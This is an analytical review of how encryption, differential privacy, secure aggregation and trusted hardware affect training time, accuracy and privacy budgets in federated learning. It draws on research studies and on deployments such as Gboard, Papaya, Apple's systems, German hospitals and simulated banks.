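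Encryption accounts for almost none of the seven extra hours. Each round took 104 seconds longer, but encrypting and decrypting an update took only 0.02 seconds, or 5 seconds over 250 rounds. The encrypted updates were 5.4 MB, far more than 66 numbers need with good packing, but sending one and receiving one per round would take 104 seconds only on a connection slower than 1 Mbit/s. DP also slowed each round by 100 seconds, although it sends no ciphertexts.

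The delay seems to have arisen at the Stockholm client, which held 63% of the records. On average, its training took 142 seconds per round and its update reached the server after 246 seconds. At 246 seconds per round, 250 rounds would take 17.1 hours, longer than the whole plain run, so this average must come mostly from the protected runs. The server needed less than a second per round. The rented machine may have caused the delay, because Azure slows this type down after long periods of heavy use. Cryptography also accounted for very little of the slowdown in Rajabi and Toorani's tests on brain recordings.

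Waiting took up much of the time in every neural-network run. The other clients' updates arrived after 54 seconds, leaving those clients idle for more than three quarters of a 246-second round. In the plain run, Stockholm's training alone accounted for 94% of the total time. Training the regression took under a second per round, while communication and coordination took roughly four seconds, about four fifths of the run.

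The roughly 5,300-fold difference in training time between the federated neural network and the one trained on pooled data overstates the slowdown from federation. The federated clients made 5,000 passes over their data. The pooled run took seven seconds, about as long as the Stockholm client needed for one pass, so it almost certainly made far fewer passes, and it used a faster machine. The federated run was also much longer than necessary, because the plain and encrypted networks stopped improving within 20 rounds and the network with DP after about 50. Up to those points, plain training took 50 minutes, HE 85 minutes and DP 3.5 hours. DP therefore took 4.2 times as long as plain training, compared with 1.66 times over the full run.

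AUC understates the damage from DP. The private network found fewer than half as many future patients as the plain one, and the private regression found almost none. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the smaller model is more sensitive to noise, but they used different noise settings for the two models, so the test can't establish this. The regression's ε was 10,000, which offers no meaningful protection. The network's ε was 1, but they don't add up the privacy loss over 250 rounds. If ε is 1 for each round, simple addition gives a total of 250.

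### Heart recordings and the 1,200% figure

In October 2026, Zorz (2026), in *Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem*, reported that encryption could add 1,200% to the computation needed to train a heart-monitoring model across hospitals. The figure comes from doctoral research that Yüksel (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Privacy-Preserving AI for Real-Time ECG Monitoring*, summarises. It used 21,799 public electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from 18,869 patients, which the research divided among simulated hospitals in four ways:

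| What each hospital holds | Added by CKKS encryption | Time ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different patients, same measurements | 30% | 1.3 | 97.8% |
| Same patients, different measurements | 456% | 5.6 | 99.9% |
| A mixture of the two | 58% | 1.6 | 98.2% |
| A mixture in which one hospital is also the server and holds the diagnoses | 1,200% | 13 | 97.1% |

The ratios are correct only if the percentages refer to time. The baseline is presumably the same federated arrangement without encryption, but Yüksel does not state it. The summary also omits the unencrypted running time, model size, number of hospitals and hardware. The abstract of the journal article on these experiments, *Federated learning with homomorphic encryption for secure real time ECG anomaly detection* (2026), gives the range as 30% to 456%, again without a baseline. Readers therefore cannot convert the 1,200% into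 hours or compare it with the cardiovascular study.

Hospitals that hold data on different patients can each train alone and need to encrypt only their updates at the end of a round. If they instead hold different measurements of the same patients, no hospital can make a prediction alone, so they have to combine encrypted intermediate results during training. With 100 batches in a round, that could mean 100 encrypted exchanges instead of one. The 30% figure is the relevant one for hospitals that want to pool what they learn from their own patients.

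The slowest arrangement may also protect the least. If the hospitals share one decryption key, as in the simplest form of HE, a hospital that also runs the server could decrypt everyone else's updates. The 99.9% accuracy in the second row means about 17 times fewer errors than training on pooled data, which reached 98.5%. Encryption can't cause that difference, so the tests probably differed in something else, such as how the researchers divided the data for testing.

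### Combining encryption with noise

Encryption takes time and bandwidth, while DP reduces accuracy, so some researchers use each for only part of the training. One version of Alt-FL, from *Balancing Privacy–Quality–Efficiency in Federated Learning through Round-Based Interleaving of Protection Techniques* (Wang, Chiasserini and Schiller, 2026), alternates between rounds with DP and rounds with HE. Other versions alternate between protected rounds on real data and unprotected rounds on synthetic data from a generator trained with DP. The baseline applies both protections in every round.

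They trained LeNet-5, an image model with 83,126 parameters, on CIFAR-10 with three simulated clients and four cores of a Xeon Platinum 8358. They ran each setting ten times and dropped the best and worst results. These are the privacy budgets when clients trained with DP until accuracy stopped improving:

| Noise multiplier | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 117,000 | 14,700 | 1,090 | 54 | 12.5 | 6.6 |

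A noise multiplier of 0.1 was enough to keep the success rate of four image-reconstruction attacks below about 0.5%. However, its ε of 14,700 provides essentially no privacy guarantee, so this protection could fail against a better attack.

Among settings with acceptable accuracy, clients using only differential privacy (DP) typically sent and received at most 20 MB each before training converged, compared with about 180 MB for fully encrypted training. However, DP needed more rounds and more computing time. At the highest noise levels, alternating between DP and encryption gave the best balance when DP covered half to three quarters of the rounds. With a noise multiplier of 1, alternating reached about 54% accuracy, two percentage points below the best setting at any noise level, and used about 100 MB of communication.

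This balance gives up the formal guarantee. Clients add no noise in an encrypted round, so DP does not limit how much their records influence the shared model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no framework yet combines the two protections into one guarantee, and they judge privacy by attack success instead. The ε values in the table apply only when every round uses DP.

Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, also train without noise but add it before anyone sees the model. Clients train on an encrypted model, and the server adds noise only to the final version or to copies that the clients decrypt to check progress, so the noise cannot build up from round to round.

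Their test used handwritten characters from 100 people, five of whom took part in each of 500 rounds. The image model has about 870,000 parameters. They compared encrypted training, with noise on the final model only, against training in which clients add noise to every update:

| Noise per client (standard deviation) | Test loss: noise every round | Test loss: noise at the end | Estimated ε: every round | Estimated ε: at the end |
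|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 9.13 | 6.02 |
| 0.07 | 2.37 | 1.09 | 7.26 | 4.32 |

The benefit grows with the noise. Even when clients inspected a noisy copy after every round, the estimated ε at the lower noise level was 8.43, below 9.13.

These ε values are estimates from simulated attacks, not guarantees. One person's data can change a model in complicated ways over 500 rounds, and nobody has a tight formula for how much noise added to the final model would hide that change. The published algorithms also have no clipping step, so there is no fixed limit on one person's influence. The baseline is also weak, because a group of colluding clients can see each noisy update. Adding the noise under secure aggregation would have hidden the individual updates without encrypted training.

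Training time is the main drawback of encryption, but Yıldırım and colleagues did not measure it. They cite a report that encrypted training of one image model took up to a week. Each decryption also requires all 100 clients to be present. In their own test, they trained 4,000 ordinary models to estimate privacy and only simulated the effect of encryption on accuracy, which was negligible by the end of training. Their result is evidence that encrypted training can avoid some of the accuracy loss from DP.

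### Why published ratios disagree

Researchers often use different baselines when they calculate the ratio of protected to unprotected running time. The ratio for the same protected run can be near 1 or in the thousands, depending on which unprotected run it is compared with and which stages are timed.

Two papers give narrower measurements. In *Efficient Federated Learning with Low-Rank Updates under Homomorphic Encryption* (2026), Ahmed, Alsharkawy and colleagues report that uploading ResNet-18 at 2 MB/s takes 22 seconds unencrypted and about 45 minutes under Paillier encryption. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Vision Transformer Learning Leveraging Lightweight Homomorphic Encryption in Medical AI* (2025) reports that CKKS encryption added only 6.5% to the time for each training pass over a set of tissue images. However, clients encrypted 768-number summaries of images instead of model updates,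 and the 6.5% figure spreads the encryption time over 30 passes.

| Protected run | Ratio | Ratio when counted differently |
|---|---|---|
| Obiefuna and colleagues, DP | 24, against pooled training | 21, against federated training |
| Sharma and colleagues, HE | 1.69, against federated training | About 8,900, against pooled training |
| Sharma and colleagues, DP | 1.66, over 250 rounds | 4.2, until the model stops improving |
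| Ahmed and colleagues, Paillier | 123, upload only | 1.7, with an hour of local training added |
| CKKS on image summaries | 1.07, spread over 30 passes | 3.0, against a single pass |

Some papers compare one protected system with another. Korkmaz and Rao (2025) describe the method in *A Selective Homomorphic Encryption Approach for Faster Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* as up to 90% faster than full encryption. A method with that speedup could still be much slower than unprotected training.

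Accuracy losses also vary with the task. Across all the settings Wang and colleagues tested, accuracy ranged from about 25% to 63% on CIFAR-10, but only from 77% to 90% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of simple clothing images. A protection tested only on easy images can therefore seem to reduce accuracy very little.

### What a comparable measurement must state

The most useful reference is the same federated training on the same machines, with only the protection switched off. Readers also need to know:

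- the number of parameters, how many of them the protection covers, and the bytes sent per round with and without it;
- the number of clients in total and per round, how many dropped out, and whether they hold different patients or different measurements;
- the processors and memory of the server and the slowest client, and whether any of them share a machine;
- the speed and delay of the network, or a statement that the times exclude it;
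- the local steps per round, the number of rounds and the rule for stopping, with the time to reach a fixed accuracy as well as the time per round;
- separate times for local training, protection, transfer and waiting;
- the adversary and, for DP, the total ε and δ, whether they cover a record or a client, and who adds the noise;
- the number of repeated runs and how much the unprotected ones differ.

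None of these studies reports all of this, though Sharma and colleagues report nearly all the timing details. They timed encryption separately, which shows that it did not cause the seven-hour delay. From the total times alone, homomorphic encryption would appear to make training 69% slower.

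## What deployed systems accept

Companies that use collaborative training in their products publish even less than researchers do about how protections affect training time and model quality. They do reveal which protections they chose, and sometimes how strong a privacy guarantee they accepted. Google has published the most, mainly about its Android keyboard, Gboard.

### Gboard with training on phones

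Gboard's language models suggest the next word and help correct typing. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty of these models, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters each. Phones computed the updates, and the server added noise with DP-FTRL, which makes the noise from different rounds partly cancel. Each round used at least 6,500 phones and a noise multiplier of 7.

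In trials, these settings produced models about as good as those trained with 500 phones and a noise multiplier of 0.54. The cohort and the noise were both 13 times larger, so the noise in the average stayed the same. But privacy loss falls with the square of the multiplier, so the loss for a phone that takes part once was about 170 times smaller. Google got much of its privacy guarantee by involving more phones, which few other organisations can do.

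With a larger cohort, each phone also participates again sooner, which weakens the privacy guarantee. Google therefore made phones wait two to six days before they could join another round. The table shows some of the next-word models. A smaller zCDP value means stronger privacy, and the last column gives the change in how often people picked a suggestion.

| Model | Estimated phones | Rounds | Most rounds per phone | zCDP | Model it replaced | Suggestions picked |
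|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | 530 | 8 | 1.86 | Word counts | +3.99% |
| German | 3.24 million | 930 | 4 | 0.48 | Word counts | +8.28% |
| English (US) | 13 million | 2,800 | 7 | 1.31 | Network without DP | −0.39% |
| English (US), with secure aggregation | 15 million | 1,360 | 2 | 0.25 | Network without DP | −0.30% |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 3 | 0.45 | Network without DP | +0.18% |

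Portugal has so few phones that cohorts of 6,500 would use all of them in 128 rounds. Larger populations generally got stronger privacy guarantees, though the number of rounds and the waiting time also affected the guarantees.

Google accepted very little loss of quality. Where a private model replaced a neural network trained without differential privacy, people picked suggestions at most 0.39% less often. The noise added for privacy may have done more harm than this figure reflects, because Google first trained the private models on public web text. In one test, that pretraining shortened training by about 1,000 rounds.

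Only the models for US English and for Spanish in Spain also used secure aggregation. For the others, the server received individual updates without this protection. Xu and colleagues call training with secure aggregation "notably slower" but give no figure. The stronger privacy guarantee for US English came from fewer rounds and longer gaps between a phone's contributions, not from secure aggregation.

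In February 2022, Google released its first Gboard language model with a formal differential privacy guarantee, a Spanish model with a zCDP of 0.81. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), Google now requires differential privacy for all new Gboard language models it trains with federated learning.

### Gboard with training inside server TEEs

Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point during the Japanese model's 38 days of training, only 8.5 million contributed, and 20.5 million never received any work. The server was more likely to pick phones that were available often or when few others were, so their owners had more influence on the model.

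In the system that Daly and colleagues described in September 2026, phones upload training examples instead of updates:

1. Google publishes the training program in a public log, along with fingerprints of the software that will run it.
2. Each phone checks the log, encrypts its examples and uploads them. The encryption ties the examples to the published program.
3. A key service, which itself runs in TEEs, releases decryption keys only to TEEs that prove they are running the published software.
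4. Those TEEs train the model, add the noise and release only the noisy results.

The key service also controls restarts. If an operator could keep crashing the program and rerunning the same round with fresh noise, averaging the results of 100 runs would cut the noise tenfold. After a crash, the key service therefore lets the program resume only from a point after the last published result.

Google collected 17.8 million uploads for the Japanese model in about six days and used all of them. That is twice as many phones as the older system reached in 38 days. The six days cover only the collection, and Daly and colleagues do not say how long the training then took. Phones rarely failed to upload, and most of those that sent nothing had no suitable data.

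The decryption keys expire, which limits how long training can take. If keys last 30 days and collection takes six of them, 3,000 rounds would have to average less than 12 minutes each. Rounds in the older system averaged about 18 minutes.

Google tested English models from the new system on live users, with 3.5 million phones in each group:

| | Production model | Best model from the new system |
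|---|---|---|
| Training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |
| Privacy budget (zCDP) | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Equivalent ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | about 7.5 | about 4.1 |
| Highest detection rate at 1% false alarms | 12% | 5% |

The last two rows are calculated from the zCDP values, assuming Gaussian noise. Typing speed and the share of words that people changed stayed about the same. Much of the difference between the budgets comes from scheduling each phone's contributions evenly. It does not come from the choice of noise method, because Daly and colleagues recalculated the production model's budget for the newer method.

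These results do not isolate the effect of the trusted hardware, because the new system also moved the computation from phones to servers and changed the schedule, and Google did not run the same server training without that hardware. The test compared the production model with the best of the new ones, and Google had tried only one training configuration per model. Daly and colleagues say training used as few as 14 machines, but do not report processor time, energy use or price.

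The largest model trained this way has 10 million parameters. Much larger models may need GPUs and faster communication between the TEEs. In single-server tests, the GPUs' trusted mode has slowed training by 11% to 48%.

### Is it safer to upload the data?

The older system kept people's typing on their phones, while the new one collects it in encrypted form. Whether this is an improvement depends partly on which version of the older system you compare it with.

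Most of the 2023 models did not use secure aggregation, so Google could have read individual updates, which can reveal the text they were computed from. In the new system, Google cannot read the uploads as long as the hardware works as intended. Outsiders can also check the program that adds the noise, whereas before, a determined phone owner could inspect the software on the phone but had to trust Google about what happened on the server.

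The main argument against the exchange is that a failure would expose more. Someone who broke into the older server could see updates that arrived while they had access, whereas someone who broke the TEEs or the key service could read the original text from millions of phones at once. Expiring keys reduce this risk, but Daly and colleagues describe the time limit as "best-effort". Bell-Clark and colleagues also list unsolved side-channel leaks, which add to the risk.

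Publishing the programs helps only if qualified people read them. Google also lets developers keep some of the processing of each person's data secret. The published code still limits how much this secret step can affect the result, apart from side-channel leaks, but outsiders cannot see exactly what the step does with someone's text.

For models that previously lacked secure aggregation, the exchange looks worthwhile because the operator can no longer see individual contributions and the guarantee is stronger. It is harder to justify as a replacement for secure aggregation combined with noise added on the phones. Google has also used that arrangement, which doesn't require trust in a chip maker and keeps the text on the phones. Someone more worried about hardware flaws than about a slower keyboard update could reasonably prefer it.

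### Meta's Papaya

Meta's system also uses trusted hardware, but phones still compute the updates. *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes how each phone hides its update with a random mask generated from a 16-byte seed. The phone sends the masked update to an ordinary server and the seed to a TEE. Once enough updates have arrived, the TEE computes the sum of the masks, and the server subtracts it from the sum of the masked updates. Phones do not need to exchange keys with one another, so they can join and leave at any time.

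Sending the seeds avoids moving whole updates into the TEE, which Huba and colleagues estimate would take about 650 milliseconds for 100 phones and a 20 MB model. The TEE still has to generate 100 masks, or about 500 million numbers if each parameter takes four bytes, and the researchers do not report how long that takes.

The system was tested by training a language model on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones. The table gives results after one million client updates.

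| How the server handles slow phones | Time | Perplexity, all users | Perplexity, users with the most data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for every phone | 130.6 hours | 68.4 | 47.8 |
| Starts 30% more phones and drops the slowest | 18.6 hours | 73.0 | 73.2 |
| Adds updates as they arrive (asynchronous) | 18.3 hours | 57.3 | 38.5 |

Dropping slow phones saved time but made the model much worse for people with a lot of data, because their phones often took longest. Asynchronous training avoided both the delay and the loss of quality. Huba and colleagues report that it was up to five times as fast as synchronous training and used about an eighth of the communication. These gains came from waiting less and updating the model more often. The study did not compare training with and without secure aggregation, so the effect of secure aggregation on training time and model quality is unknown.

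Papaya deferred differential privacy to future work, so it gave no formal guarantee about how much the finished model could reveal. Adding differential privacy could remove some of the speed advantage, because the fastest setting updated the model after every 100 contributions, and averaging so few leaves more noise in each update. With 5 million parameters and a noise multiplier of 1, the noise in an average of 100 contributions would be about 22 times the clipping limit, compared with about a third of the limit when averaging over 6,500 phones.

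### Apple's systems

Apple avoids some of the overhead of privacy protections by training less. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes phones that test different settings for a feature and report how well each one works. The server then chooses which settings to try next. Tuning 6 to 11 settings for ranking news articles increased daily article views by almost 2% in live tests. Each phone reports a few scores instead of millions of parameters, which reveals far less and takes little bandwidth.

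Apple's system can also train neural networks. Phones add some noise to their updates and encrypt them, a central service decrypts and averages them in memory, and the server adds more noise. Apple left out secure aggregation. Paulik and colleagues point out that its overhead grew with the square of the number of phones, which limited each group to hundreds of phones. That objection applies to the 2017 protocol but not to newer ones such as Willow. Paulik and colleagues do not report a privacy budget or training time.

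A later Apple study, *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025), reports a privacy budget, but only for a simulation. The simulation trained a model to choose which app should handle a request to the virtual assistant. At ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶, accuracy was 85.2% with 10,000 phones per round and 83.0% with 1,000, compared with 85.6% for ordinary central training. The smaller cohort did worse partly because of noise and partly because it processed a tenth as much data over the same 500 rounds.

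Apple then trained on real phones and tested the resulting model on about 15 million devices for two weeks. The assistant completed 0.07% more tasks and asked people to choose between apps 15.6% less often. The older model had learned from outdated server data, and Ji and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to newer data. A product team may accept some noise if private training gives it access to data it could not otherwise use. The study does not state the privacy budget or duration of the live training.

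### Hospitals and banks

Hospitals often rely on access controls and agreements between institutions. *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer for cardiac CT* describes how eight German university hospitals trained a heart-imaging model over 20 rounds through a server at Heidelberg University. The network used encrypted connections, passwords and a list of approved addresses, which keep outsiders out but do not hide a hospital's update from the server.

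*Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends secure aggregation as the most practical starting point for hospitals. It rates the operating cost of secure aggregation as medium and that of homomorphic encryption as very high, though these ratings are not measurements.

The added training time can be modest when there are few clients. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning with Homomorphic Encryption* reports a test of its hospital software with a 19 MB model that outlines the spleen in CT scans. Clients trained on a V100 graphics card, on the same machine as the server, for 100 rounds:

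| Clients | Without encryption | With encryption | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 h 57 min | 5 h 57 min | 1.20 |
| 4 | 5 h 11 min | 6 h 0 min | 1.16 |
| 8 | 5 h 18 min | 6 h 22 min | 1.20 |

Encryption increased each message to 283 MB, about 15 times its original size. The messages were sent within one machine, which avoided most of the delay they would cause between hospitals. On a 10 MB/s connection, each upload would take 28 seconds instead of 2. A hospital that trains for several minutes per round could probably accept that delay. The very high rating may therefore be due more to the work of managing keys and software than to the added hours, at least for models of this size.

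Banks have made less progress than some descriptions suggest. Daly and colleagues cite *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026) as an example of training on data held by banks. The paper has co-authors from J.P. Morgan, BNY and Royal Bank of Canada, but it describes a proof of concept with five simulated banks and 200,000 invented transactions at each.

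The model was a small network with three hidden layers. Its F1 score was 0.903 after 20 federated rounds, where 1 is perfect. Pooling the data gave 0.925, while banks that trained alone averaged only 0.643, because each had seen only some types of fraud. In a longer test of 100 rounds, differential privacy lowered the score:

| Privacy budget per transaction | F1 score |
|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 0.920 |
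| ε = 50 | 0.889 |
| ε = 10 | 0.879 |
| ε = 1 | 0.791 |

Even at the strictest privacy setting, training together did much better than each bank training alone, so a bank with no other way to share data might accept the loss. But the privacy guarantee applies to each transaction rather than each customer, so at ε = 10 a customer with 20 transactions could have a total ε of 200.

Roth and colleagues left secure aggregation for later work and do not report how much training time it would add. They suggest that it would make their system less dependent on the assumption that all banks behave honestly. Secure aggregation alone would not do this, because it hides malicious updates as well as honest ones.

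### Published privacy budgets

*Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, by Google researcher Xu, describes ε = 10 as a reasonable guarantee and ε = 1 as a strong one, provided δ is small. The new English keyboard model's guarantee falls between the two. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* reports zCDP values of only 0.014 to 0.15 for some other recent Gboard models.

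The values on the same list are hard to compare across companies. Microsoft appears to use ε = 4 as its standard for machine learning, covering six months of a person's data. For a Google model that helps people select text on Android, ε is given only as "in the hundreds", without specifying whether it protects a record or a person. Apple publishes values of 2 to 16 per day for several kinds of usage statistics. Someone who contributes every day for a month at ε = 4 could reach a total of 120. Apple's figures cover usage statistics, so they don't give the budgets for its trained models.

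### Phones, institutions and data centres

| System | Main protection | Left out | Published budget | Published cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard, older system | DP | Secure aggregation for most models | zCDP 0.25–1.86 for next-word models | Suggestions picked up to 0.39% less often |
| Gboard, newer system | TEEs and DP | Keeping the data on the phone | zCDP 0.215 for English | No clear change in typing; server cost unpublished |
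| Papaya | Secure aggregation with a TEE | DP | None | None |
| Apple's app selection | DP and encrypted uploads | Secure aggregation | ε = 2, simulation only | 0.4 points of accuracy, simulation only |
| German hospitals | Encrypted connections and access controls | Hiding updates from the server | None | None |
| Simulated banks | DP | Secure aggregation | ε = 1 to 50 per transaction | F1 score lower by 0.03 to 0.13 |

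Differential privacy is practical for companies that can train on millions of phones. Their main difficulty is waiting for phones to become available, but they can tolerate weeks of training because an older keyboard model keeps working in the meantime.

When hospitals or banks train a model together, there are too few of them for added noise to hide a whole institution's data, so they can only protect individual records. They can tolerate slower cryptography because only a few well-connected servers exchange updates, and only once per round. Contracts may reduce the risk that participants misuse updates, but they don't mathematically limit what the model reveals.

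In a data centre, the operator controls the machines and pays for all the computing. Trusted hardware suits this setting better than training on encrypted data because the machines exchange data frequently. Google's newer keyboard system moves training from phones to the data centre, which removes most of the waiting but makes Google pay for work that people's phones used to do.

None of these operators has published the full cost of protection in a live system, including staff time, energy and failed runs. OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* describes a related problem in which organisations struggle to develop good practice because they know little about one another's choices. The registry collects details of differential privacy deployments, but a hospital planning a budget would also need the running time and price of the same training without protection.
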